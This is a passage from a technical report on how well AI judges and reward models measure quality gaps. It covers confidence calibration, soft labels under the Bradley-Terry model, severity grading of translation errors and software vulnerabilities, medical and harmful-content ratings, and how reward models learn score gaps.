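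These thresholds depend on which systems are compared. A 2-point BLEU gain matched human preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems came from different teams. Kocmi and colleagues also warn against using statistical significance as a substitute for the thresholds, because adding sentences to the test set makes even a tiny difference significant while its size stays about the same.

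Kargi and Salinas found the same kind of curve for AI judges on single answers, with agreement rising from 53% at tiny score gaps to 85% at large ones. Both curves show how far to trust the direction of a difference, but not how much better people thought the winner was.

### Disagreements that no rescaling can fix

Stretching or shrinking a judge's scale can't change the order of the models, so it can't correct a judge that ranks them differently from people. Han and Kim compared their five judges' rankings of nine models with the human ranking. They also looked at the 23 pairs of models for which the human votes showed a statistically clear winner.

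| Judge | Pairs of models in the opposite order to people, out of 36 | Clear winner found, out of 23 | Same winner as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 14 | 7 |

The first column follows from the rank correlations that Han and Kim report. On the pairs where Luna found a clear winner, it agreed with the human voters no more often than chance. Repeating the comparison wouldn't have helped much, because even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to settle on the human winner for 16 of the 23 pairs. The two small judges matched voters better than the larger Claude models did, which shows that their preferences were closer to the voters' but doesn't show that their verdicts were more correct.

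With only nine models, the rankings alone can't show whether a judge's disagreements with voters are systematic or random. The results by developer suggest some are systematic. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite rated models from their own developers higher than voters did, while Haiku rated its developer's models lower, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models. All five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. A single beta can't remove these preferences. An extra term for the developer could, but estimating it requires human votes on that developer's models.

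The choice of judge can matter more than any of the errors in distance described above. Kargi and Salinas note that on Arena-Hard, which compares each model with a fixed opponent, one judge gave Gemini 2.5 a win rate of 79.0% and another gave it 49.1%, which moved it from second place to eighth. If both judges compared it with the same opponent, the difference is about 236 Elo points. The published margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points because they covered the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

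A correction also applies only to the judge it was fitted to. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that companies can change a closed model without notice or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which several benchmarks had used as their judge. A new version may be harsher, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the Brazilian essays, or use a wider range of scores, and then the old beta no longer fits. Developers who use an open-weight judge can keep the same version, but they still need new human votes when the prompts or the models being compared change.

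## Does an AI evaluator's confidence match how often it is right?

An AI evaluator's confidence usually doesn't match how often it is right. AI judges tend to be overconfident, and some are about as confident when wrong as when right. Some recent reward models look better calibrated, but only on tests with fixed right answers, which don't measure how people would vote. Overconfidence also distorts a reward model's estimates of quality gaps, because the standard training method turns the model's confidence that one response is better into the difference between the two scores.

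### Being sure and seeing a big difference

A judge's confidence that one answer is better is separate from how much better that answer is. A judge can rightly be 99% sure that an answer is better without a typo than with one, even though the difference is trivial. Now suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and the judge knows that one dose would kill the patient but not which one. It can be certain that the gap is enormous, but it should be only 50% confident in each answer.

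In practice, confidence and gap size are related because large differences are easier to see. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 choose between chatbot answers that it had scored equally when rating them separately. Its choices matched the reference 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close together and 94.1% when they were far apart. A well-calibrated judge should therefore be more confident about larger gaps on average. But confidence, like choice frequency, can't exceed 100%, however large the gap.

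### How training turns confidence into a gap

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead of human annotators to produce preference labels. They asked it which of two responses was better, read the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2", and averaged these over both orders of the responses. The result is a soft label, such as a probability of 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. They then trained a reward model to give scores that reproduce these probabilities under the Bradley-Terry formula.

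If p is the soft label for answer A and P is the reward model's own win probability for A, training minimises

loss = −p log(P) − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P equals p. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the gap that the label implies:

rA − rB = log(p/(1 − p))

A label of 0.75 implies a gap of 1.10, 0.99 implies 4.60, and 0.999 implies 6.91. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more to the gap than going from 0.5 to 0.9. If a judge is 99% sure about both a typo and a dangerous medical error, its labels imply the same gap for each.

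An overconfident judge exaggerates quality gaps. If it gives 99% confidence to verdicts that are right only 75% of the time, its labels imply gaps about four times too large.

### Right according to whom?

Whether a judge is well calibrated depends on whether we compare its confidence with individual votes or with the majority's verdict. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, 60% of people prefer answer A, and a judge gives A a 60% chance every time. If we ask one randomly chosen person per pair, A should win about 60 times, so the judge is well calibrated. But the majority prefers A in all 100 pairs, so the judge looks 40 percentage points underconfident when we check it against the majority's verdict.

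A second judge that gives A a 99% chance in every pair would be almost perfectly calibrated against the majority vote but 39 points overconfident against individual votes. The first judge's 60% implies a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and the second judge's 99% implies a gap of 4.60, so choosing the majority vote instead of individual votes as the reference can change the "correct" gap by a factor of eleven.

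It makes sense to check an AI evaluator's confidence against individual human votes for matters of taste and against a fixed answer for arithmetic. The two references can give different results. If voters find a wrong proof more persuasive than a correct one, a judge calibrated to their votes should give the correct proof less than a 50% chance of winning.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

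The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask it for a number. Another is to read the probability the model assigned to its verdict, "A" or "B". *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared the two methods on human preference data, excluding ties. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

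| Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, token probability | Separation, stated | Separation, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 73.1% | 0.146 | 0.239 | 0.497 | 0.658 |
| RewardBench | 75.7% | 0.128 | 0.210 | 0.496 | 0.727 |
| Chatbot Arena | 75.1% | 0.129 | 0.218 | 0.477 | 0.709 |

An AI evaluator's stated confidence has a lower calibration error than its token probabilities, but it is useless for telling good verdicts from bad ones. The token probabilities are much too high, yet they do help distinguish good verdicts from bad. Choosing by calibration error alone would therefore favor the wrong method here.

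AI judges can also be highly confident when they are wrong or contradict themselves. In a test from *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, judges picked the more relevant of two passages for a search query. On one dataset, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. When judges reversed their preference after the passages swapped places, they were more than 95% confident in both orders about three quarters of the time.

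Badshah and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the token probabilities from both orders. If a judge gives A a 95% chance when A comes first and 15% when A comes second, the average is 55%, and the implied gap drops from 2.94 to 0.20. In most of their tests, the average was better calibrated than stated confidence or a single token probability. Averaging doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders.

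Developers who only want to discard doubtful verdicts don't need confidence to equal accuracy, as long as the two rise together. Badshah and colleagues used labelled pairs to choose a confidence cut-off that should keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below a set limit. With a limit of 10%, the actual error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. The guarantee applies only to new pairs that resemble the labelled ones, and it covers which item in a pair is better, not by how much.

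A third source of confidence is repeated sampling. If a judge picks A in eight runs out of ten, its confidence in A is 80%. This measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake in every run has 100% confidence in the wrong answer, and extra runs don't correct this. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that going from 10 runs to 30 reduced the calibration error of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, only from 0.140 to 0.137.

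With a reward model, confidence comes from the score difference, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a win probability. This works only if the scores are on the scale the formula assumes. Multiplying every score by three changes none of the verdicts but raises a 73% win probability to 95%.

### How large the overconfidence can be

Landesberg also measured the calibration of stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. Stored scores for the answers gave each pair a fixed reference verdict rather than a share of human votes. The next table covers the pairs where the judge gave A a chance of being better above 80% or below 20%. The last two columns convert the probabilities into Bradley-Terry gaps, which are negative where B is better.

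| Source and range | Average probability given to A | How often A was better | Gap implied by the judge | Gap implied by the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, above 80% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| Token, above 80% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 3.89 | 0.45 |
| Stated, below 20% | 0.17 | 0.12 | −1.59 | −1.99 |
| Token, below 20% | 0.03 | 0.31 | −3.48 | −0.80 |

At the top of the range, the token probabilities imply a gap nearly nine times too large, while the stated probabilities imply one about 70% too large. At the bottom, the stated probabilities slightly understate the gap.

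Landesberg reports average errors of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities, counting each fifth of the probability range equally. Most token probabilities were in the top or bottom fifth, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29, so the error on a typical pair was probably larger than 0.27. The stated probabilities were also unreliable in part of the range. Where they averaged 0.69, A was better only 46% of the time.

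A reward model can learn more of this exaggeration if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the mistakes are random, and for a group of similar pairs, 61% of the labels give the better answer 0.98 and 39% give it 0.02. The labels average 0.61, and a reward model that can't tell the pairs apart will settle near that average, which implies roughly the right gap. But if the judge makes mistakes because it favours long answers, the reward model can learn that pattern and reproduce the exaggerated gaps.

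### Why Constitutional AI clamped its labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes using labels from one language model to train a chatbot to be harmless. Given two responses and a principle, such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say, the labelling model picked the less harmful response. Anthropic then used the probabilities it assigned to the two responses as soft labels to train a reward model.

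When the labelling model answered straight away, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on test questions with known answers, and soft labels gave much better results than plain wins and losses.

The researchers also tried having the model reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, so the model then gave that option a probability close to 100%. That probability mostly reflected what the model had just written and no longer showed how close the decision had been. This version also used a different labelling model, already trained on human feedback, which may have contributed to the high probabilities. Training on these labels produced a chatbot that gave more extreme responses.

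The researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a set range with the nearest end of the range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.60, 0.8 to a gap of 1.39, and 0.6 to a gap of 0.41.

Clamping limits the damage but doesn't recover the lost information. If nearly every label was close to 0 or 1 before clamping, nearly every label became 0.4 or 0.6, and they all implied about the same gap. The clamped labels probably weren't well calibrated either, since a labeller that is right 80% of the time should give 0.8. The benefit may have come from keeping all the gaps small. The researchers based their choice on the general quality of the chatbot's responses and didn't measure calibration after clamping.

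Sampling several pieces of reasoning for each pair would have restored some gradation to the labels, because four votes out of five give a label of 0.8. The researchers found that averaging five samples made the labelling model slightly more accurate on test questions, but this multiplies the computation needed for each label.

### Training judges to predict the vote

Li and colleagues trained judges to report what share of people would prefer each answer. In their most successful version, the judge writes a probability p that B is better, and then receives a reward of

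1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if a single voter preferred B and 0 otherwise. The judge never sees the full split of votes, but honest probabilities still earn the most. If 70% of voters prefer B, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 and reporting 1 earns 0.70.

The table compares this judge's calibration error with that of untrained judges. Rescaling here means dividing the log-odds of every token probability by one constant, called a temperature, which the researchers fitted on separate data.

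| Source of confidence | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated immediately | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Stated after written reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Share of 30 samples | 0.137 | 0.208 |
| Token probability | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| Trained to predict the vote | 0.088 | 0.102 |

Training clearly improved Qwen's calibration, but Gemma's was no better than with rescaling or with asking for a number after written reasoning. Training also made both judges more accurate. Compared with using token probabilities, it raised agreement with the majority from 81% to 87% for Gemma and from 74% to 86% for Qwen.

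Individual predictions were still rough. The trained Gemma's probabilities had a root-mean-square error of about 28 percentage points in predicting the actual vote share, compared with 29 for the rescaled token probabilities. Some of that error is noise, because each vote share came from only ten votes.

The votes also came from an AI model, because few datasets have enough human votes per pair. Li and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash vote as different personas. This produced the distribution of preferences that the method requires, but the distribution is one model's imitation of human disagreement. If the personas agree with each other more than real people do, a judge that predicts their votes perfectly will still exaggerate how lopsided human votes are. The trained Gemma agreed with human annotators on 73% of another dataset, but that figure measures only which option it preferred, not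 how accurate its probabilities were.

### Calibrated overall and wrong for each group

A judge can be well calibrated on average because its errors cancel. Suppose it reports 80% confidence on 200 verdicts. It is right in 70% of the 100 verdicts where it chose the longer answer and 90% of the 100 where it chose the shorter one, so its overall accuracy is 80%. But 80% confidence implies a gap of 1.39 for every verdict, when the gap should be 0.85 where it chose the longer answer and 2.20 where it chose the shorter one.

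*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) treats the known biases of AI judges as calibration errors. For example, a judge that favours its own developer's models is overconfident whenever it picks one of their answers. The paper corrects these errors with multicalibration, which requires confidence to match the reference within many overlapping groups and at each level of confidence. The method starts with the judge's original probabilities and a numerical summary of each prompt and its answers. It then finds groups where the judge's confidence is consistently too high or too low, and adjusts that confidence.

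The correction does not require naming the groups in advance. The paper proves a limit on how much bias can remain in any group, provided the numerical summary captures the pattern of the judge's errors there. Naming a group, such as "the longer answer came first", gives a stronger guarantee because the method no longer has to infer which comparisons belong to it. On five sets of preference data, the correction reduced errors for both named and unnamed groups and made the judges' predictions more accurate.

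The judge is measured against human choices between two answers, so "bias" here means a departure from how people vote. If people themselves favour long answers, a perfectly multicalibrated judge will favour them just as much. A developer who thinks people overrate length needs a different reference.

### Reward models

*LEARNING ORDINAL PROBABILISTIC REWARD FROM PREFERENCES* (2026) describes a reward model that spreads probability over the scores from 1 to 9 instead of giving a single score. Its win probability for answer A is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A second version also learns from answers labelled bad, normal or good, and training pushes their scores towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively.

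| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

These figures come from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. The researchers grouped the scores into the three quality levels and compared them with fixed correct labels, which GPT-4o and people had checked.

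Much of the improvement in calibration may come from the improvement in accuracy. If the baseline was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 96%. A model that kept the same confidence while its accuracy rose to 90.90% would have a calibration error of about 5.4%, close to the reported 5.18%. The final model may therefore make fewer mistakes without being any better at recognising them.

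The result doesn't show that the score gaps are the right size either. The researchers chose the score ranges, so they partly determined how far apart a bad answer and a good one would score. Training also pushes scores towards the ends of the scale.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained reward models on how users reacted to chatbot answers in 186,000 real exchanges, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. On a benchmark with fixed right answers, the calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model called ArmoRM. But Peng and colleagues first converted score differences into confidence with the formula

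confidence = 1/(1+exp(−(a × difference + b)))

and chose a and b to fit half of the benchmark before testing on the other half. The low error therefore shows that score differences can predict accuracy after conversion. It doesn't show that the raw differences were already in Bradley-Terry units. The differences do carry information, since the model was right 87% of the time on the half of the pairs where they were largest, and its accuracy on all pairs was below 80%.

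Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models on RewardBench 2 without fitting a conversion. Each prompt again has a fixed right answer, here one of four options. The researchers calculated each answer's chance of being best using the Bradley-Terry model extended to several options. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the match wasn't perfect. It was closest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that in maths a tiny slip makes the whole answer wrong, so a reward model can reasonably give high confidence to a nearly perfect answer that is incorrect.

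### Corrections for a new task

Rescaling with a temperature divides every implied gap by the same number, much as the fitted beta did for score gaps on leaderboards. It takes little compute and often works well, but the right number depends on the task.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 13 judges, most of them small, on eight tasks including maths, coding and reading comprehension. The judges stated the probability that each answer was correct, and the answers were mostly checked against a fixed right answer. For the eight main judges, the mean squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) averaged 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time.

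A confidence correction fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. Developers can't reliably predict this by comparing how often the judged answers are right on each task, because the difference only weakly predicted how well a correction would transfer. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples alone, since two tasks can look identical until someone checks the answers.

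When there are several judges, their disagreements give some information about how reliable each one is, without human labels. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a reliability term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates it from the judges' comparisons alone. Judges with higher estimated reliability also made fewer contradictory choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The method gave better rankings than simple averaging, but it can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

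Fitting the correction to a few labels from the new task is more dependable. When Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature to 16 such labels, the share of cases the correction made worse fell to 9%.

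## Can AI evaluators tell a minor fault from a serious one?

The best AI evaluators now find more of the serious errors in a translation than a professional linguist does, and they grade the severity of those they find about as well. Matching professionals at grading is a modest standard, because they often disagree about severity. Outside translation, the evidence is thinner. Models overrate the severity of software vulnerabilities, seem to underrate that of the most harmful content, and show no consistent bias in medicine.

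### What a severity grade is worth

Finding a fault and grading its severity are separate tasks. Machine translation is the best field for studying the difference, because its researchers have long graded errors individually.

The standard scheme for grading translations is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks each faulty passage, names the type of error and labels it minor or major, and a formula turns the labels into a score. Under the rules of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2025), a minor error carries a penalty of 1 point (0.1 if it is only punctuation) and a major error carries a penalty of 5. Critical errors count as major, so a mistranslated drug dose may be penalized no more than a confusing sentence.

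Suppose translation A has one major error and translation B has three minor ones. A scores −5 and B scores −3, so B is better by 2 points. If an evaluator finds all four errors but labels A's error minor, A scores −1 and wins by 2 points, so one wrong severity label out of four reverses the comparison.

The weights are a convention, and they can also reverse a comparison. WMT (2026) starts from 100 and deducts 10 points for each marked major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so a major error counts as much as four minor ones, instead of five under the older weights. A translation with nine minor errors scores higher than one with two major errors under the older weights (−9 against −10) but lower under the newer ones (77.5 against 80).

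Because major errors are rarer but carry larger penalties, an evaluator can match most severity labels and still get the score badly wrong. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists marked errors in English–Russian translations. One set of annotations averages 3.99 minor and 1.13 major errors per translation, excluding trivial ones. Major errors are 22% of that total but account for 59% of the penalty, because each counts five points and a minor error counts one. An evaluator that found every error but called them all minor would match 78% of the severity labels and understate the penalty by 47%.

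### Grading errors in translations

In 2023, two methods, GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM, showed that a general-purpose language model could mark errors in the MQM style from instructions and a few examples. Two years later, automatic systems were still far behind people in WMT's evaluation task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared the passages each system marked with those a human annotator marked, character by character, and gave half credit for the right passage with the wrong severity. Each system's F1 score balances the share of the annotator's errors that the system found against the share of its marks that were correct. The best system averaged 13.5% and a second human annotator averaged 47.5%.

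That gap arose mainly because the systems failed to mark the same passages as the annotators. A system that marked every passage exactly but got every severity wrong would have scored 50%, so bad severity grading can't explain most of the gap.

Some of those failures may have been the annotators' mistakes, because a system loses points for marking a real error that the annotator missed. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the *Beyond Prompts* researchers, found that WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that careful professionals found in the same translations.

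Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out that WMT's measure counted characters and so gave long errors more weight than short ones, although an error's length has nothing to do with its severity. The ranking also depended on how they combined the results. Of 13 systems, one came last when they pooled all the errors and second when they averaged the results translation by translation. The 2026 rules count errors instead of characters, give a major error four times the weight of a minor one, and reduce the credit when the severities disagree.

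Popov and colleagues distinguish more clearly between finding an error and grading its severity. Three experts independently marked each of 600 translations on a severity scale from 1 to 5, where levels 2 and 3 correspond to minor errors in MQM and levels 4 and 5 to major ones. The researchers used two experts as references and compared both with the third expert and a range of language models. The table covers errors that the reference expert rated 4 or 5.

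| Annotator | Serious errors found | Found and rated at least 3 | Share of found errors rated at least 3 | Errors rated 4 or 5 per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3% | 54.0% | 83% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% | 82% | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% | 79% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% | 84% | 1.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 53.1% | 73% | 0.93 |

(The fourth column is the third divided by the second, so it is approximate.)

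GPT-5.4 found more of the serious errors than the third expert did, without marking many more errors overall. When it found a serious error, it was about as likely as the expert to rate it at least 3. GPT-4.1 found nearly as many serious errors but underrated more of them, so an evaluator that is good at finding errors may still misjudge how serious they are.

The threshold in the table is lenient, because a serious error rated 3 becomes a minor error in MQM and loses four fifths of its weight. This is the mistake that reversed the comparison between A and B. So the share of serious errors that keep their full weight must be lower than the figures in the table, for both people and models. The matching was also lenient, because one shared character was enough to count as a match. Perrella and colleagues show that this rule favours evaluators that mark long passages.

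AI evaluators also make the opposite mistake, rating errors as serious when an expert does not. About 36% of the errors that GPT-5.4 rated 4 or 5 didn't match any that the reference expert had rated so highly, compared with 35% for the third expert. GPT-5.4 gave about 50% more serious ratings than the reference expert, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 25% fewer. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports that models were too critical of Chinese–English translations. Models judging translations err in both directions, so no single correction could remove the errors.

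Finding more errors didn't make GPT-5.4 better at comparing translations. When the researchers converted its marks into MQM scores, it picked the better of two translations 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the third expert. Misjudging severity could be part of the reason, but so could marking errors that weren't there.

### Small errors and total failures

Agreement is lowest on minor errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested four models on public WMT data and counted a match only if both annotators marked overlapping passages and gave them the same severity.

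| F1 | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 data, major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| 2023 data, minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| 2025 data, major errors | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| 2025 data, minor errors | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

These figures combine finding errors with grading their severity, so we can't tell from them which of the two the evaluators do badly. A single minor error matters less than a serious one, but as translation systems improve, minor errors come to account for most of the difference between good systems.

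Models can also miss a total failure. About 60% of the 2025 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions were to give zero to a translation in the wrong language or variety, and the human annotators consistently did. But the four models gave these translations high scores because the translations were accurate in every other respect.

Lavie and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested whether automatic scores could identify catastrophic translations, which a person had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the cut-off that worked best for each system. For Egyptian Arabic, a second annotator reached an F1 of 98%, GPT-4.1 84% and Claude 4 77%. If about 60% of the translations were catastrophic, flagging every translation would have scored 75%, so Claude's scores hardly helped. For Russian, where such failures seem to have been much rarer,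 the second annotator scored only 13% and the two models did slightly better. A wrong language variety is obvious to anyone who knows to look for it, but where catastrophes are rare and less clear-cut, people may not agree well enough for their scores to serve as a reference.

### Software vulnerabilities

Security teams grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor records eight properties of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether it exposes confidential data. A fixed formula turns these properties into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five levels: none, low, medium, high or critical.

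In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report flaws for a reward. For each report, the software's vendor and the researcher had already agreed on the CVSS properties. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the study covered 30 combinations of model and prompt.

The best combinations gave exactly the right level to 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Agreement within one level of the reference ranged from 58% to 95%, but the scale has so few levels that always answering "medium" would have reached 82%.

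The models mostly erred by scoring reports too high. Every combination did this for at least 45% of the reports, and the worst did it for 91%. The mistakes clustered most clearly among the 25 low-severity reports. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of them. The models differed from one another on serious reports, labelling between 2 and 46 reports critical when 43 were.

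Feng and colleagues suggest that a low severity score is harder to justify than a high one. One plausible attack is enough for a high score, but a low score requires evidence that nothing worse could happen, which reports rarely include. In the four reports they examined closely, models assumed the worst when information was missing and treated phrases such as "could lead to" as if the damage had already happened. Report writers also have a reason to stress the worst case, since rewards usually rise with severity.

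A newer model made the same kind of mistake. One report described a flaw that let someone change an account's email address without a password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, which the report never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers had the report rewritten to separate what the reporter observed from what they claimed, the model scored the flaw 4.2. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 3.5, but Huntr scored it 8.1, so whether 6.1 was too high or too low depends on which label you trust. The two sources' labels differed on three of the four reports.

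A method that gets more severity levels right can still produce less accurate scores. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) tested a model without special training on short descriptions of security flaws. In a sample of 2,000, the severity label the model wrote was right 20.8% of the time, while the level calculated from the properties it listed was right 43.5% of the time. Yet the calculated scores were off by an average of 2.08 points, compared with 1.58 for the scores the model wrote. Training on labelled examples raised the share of correct levels to 69.6%, though a simple method based on word counts reached 65.3%.

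Averages over the eight properties can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 31,000 descriptions, and GPT-5 got about 79% of the individual properties right. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of the flaws. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to occur together, but one wrong property can be enough to change the severity level.

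### Medical answers

Medical studies mostly compare overall ratings of an answer, or verdicts on whether it is acceptable, rather than grades for particular errors. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) had licensed clinicians and a panel of language models rate how AI agents dealt with patients. The panel was within one level of the clinicians on 79% to 93% of ratings, depending on the quality being rated, and agreement was lowest for clinical safety. Clinicians were within one level of each other on 63% to 93% of ratings. When the panel disagreed with the clinicians, it tended to give lower scores.

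*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found the opposite. Four AI judges and two clinicians decided whether 50 answers dealt appropriately with gaps in the information, and every judge approved more answers than the stricter clinician did. Part of this leniency comes from using the stricter clinician as the reference, since the other clinician would look lenient by that standard too. Fifty answers are also too few for a firm conclusion.

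In mental health, *MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model grade the severity of harm in counselling replies and counted a grade of 2 or more as harmful. Two experts separately judged whether each reply was harmful, yes or no. The model matched the experts on 78% to 87% of the replies, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The two figures can differ this much when one answer is far more common than the other. If 85 replies out of 100 are harmful, an evaluator that calls all 100 harmful agrees with the experts 85% of the time and has a kappa of zero.

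The model caught at least 91.5% of the replies the experts considered harmful. Where the model and the experts agreed least, most disagreements must therefore have been false alarms, which suggests over-grading. But the experts never graded severity, so the study tests where the model draws the line between harmful and harmless, not whether it can tell a slightly unhelpful reply from one that puts a patient's life at risk.

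*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported how often AI judges agreed with experts. The median agreement was 83%. In one study it describes, the judge and experts agreed 80% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59 because one rating was so common. If serious harm is rare in a test set, a judge can miss most of it without lowering its average agreement much.

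### Hateful and harmful content

In the hate speech study described earlier, Sachdeva and Boudol also compared each of nine models' answers with the median human answer to every item on the questionnaire. The average quadratic-weighted kappa ranged from 0.70, for whether a comment was hate speech, to 0.92, for how respectful it was. It was 0.79 for calls for genocide, the most extreme item, but this was the only one of the ten items on which the models agreed with one another less than people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 against 0.64.

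Other studies suggest that models are too lenient on serious faults. In *StereoTales* (2026), people and 23 models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were. Individual models avoided the highest rating, 5, which compressed the serious end of the scale.

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that people considered more of the outputs from three small models harmful than AI raters did. The AI raters also sometimes ranked outputs in the wrong order. Among several answers to a question about how to rob someone, Llama-70B rated one the most harmful even though it described only the setting and left out practical details, such as how to approach the victim. All the other raters rated the answers differently.

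## How do reward models learn how much better one answer is?

Most reward models learn the size of quality gaps only indirectly, because developers usually train them on which answer won, not on how much better it was. The gap between two scores therefore depends on the training procedure and the answer pairs used in training, as well as on quality. Developers can add strength labels such as "much better" in several ways, which sometimes makes a reward model rank answers more accurately. There is much less evidence that these labels make the score gaps the right size, because nearly all the tests check only whether the model scores the better answer higher.

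### What wins and losses can teach

Take a pair in which a person preferred answer A to answer B. Call the gap d = rA − rB, and write σ(x) for 1/(1+exp(−x)), the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a gap into a win probability. The standard training loss is

loss = −log σ(d)

If many people vote on the pair, votes for A raise the gap (A's score minus B's) and votes for B lower it. These effects balance when the gap equals the log-odds of A's share of the votes, as with soft labels. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that this ideal gap equals the true difference in reward if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model is flexible enough to represent that difference.

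When a pair of answers has only one vote, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap between their scores grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, so no finite gap is best. The final gap depends on when training stops, how large each training step is and whether anything penalises large scores.

A reward model can still learn something about the size of a quality gap from single votes, because it gives similar pairs it can't tell apart the same gap, one that fits the average of their votes. A model that memorises individual pairs loses this benefit. When Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the HelpSteer2-Preference data, more than one pass through the pairs led to overfitting and a drastically higher loss on held-out pairs.

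The plain loss doesn't fix the level of the scores either. The best of these reward models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues also trained regression models to predict people's helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Those models' scores typically stay within that range, so a 4 means "perfectly helpful" on any prompt.

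### Picking the best of several answers widens the gaps

Developers often build their training pairs by generating several candidate answers, having a person or an AI judge pick the best, and pairing it with a worse one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what this does to the learned gaps. In the simplest case, the rejected answer is a fresh random answer from the same source as the candidates. The gap that minimises the plain loss is then

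gap = N × log(F(A)/F(B)) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

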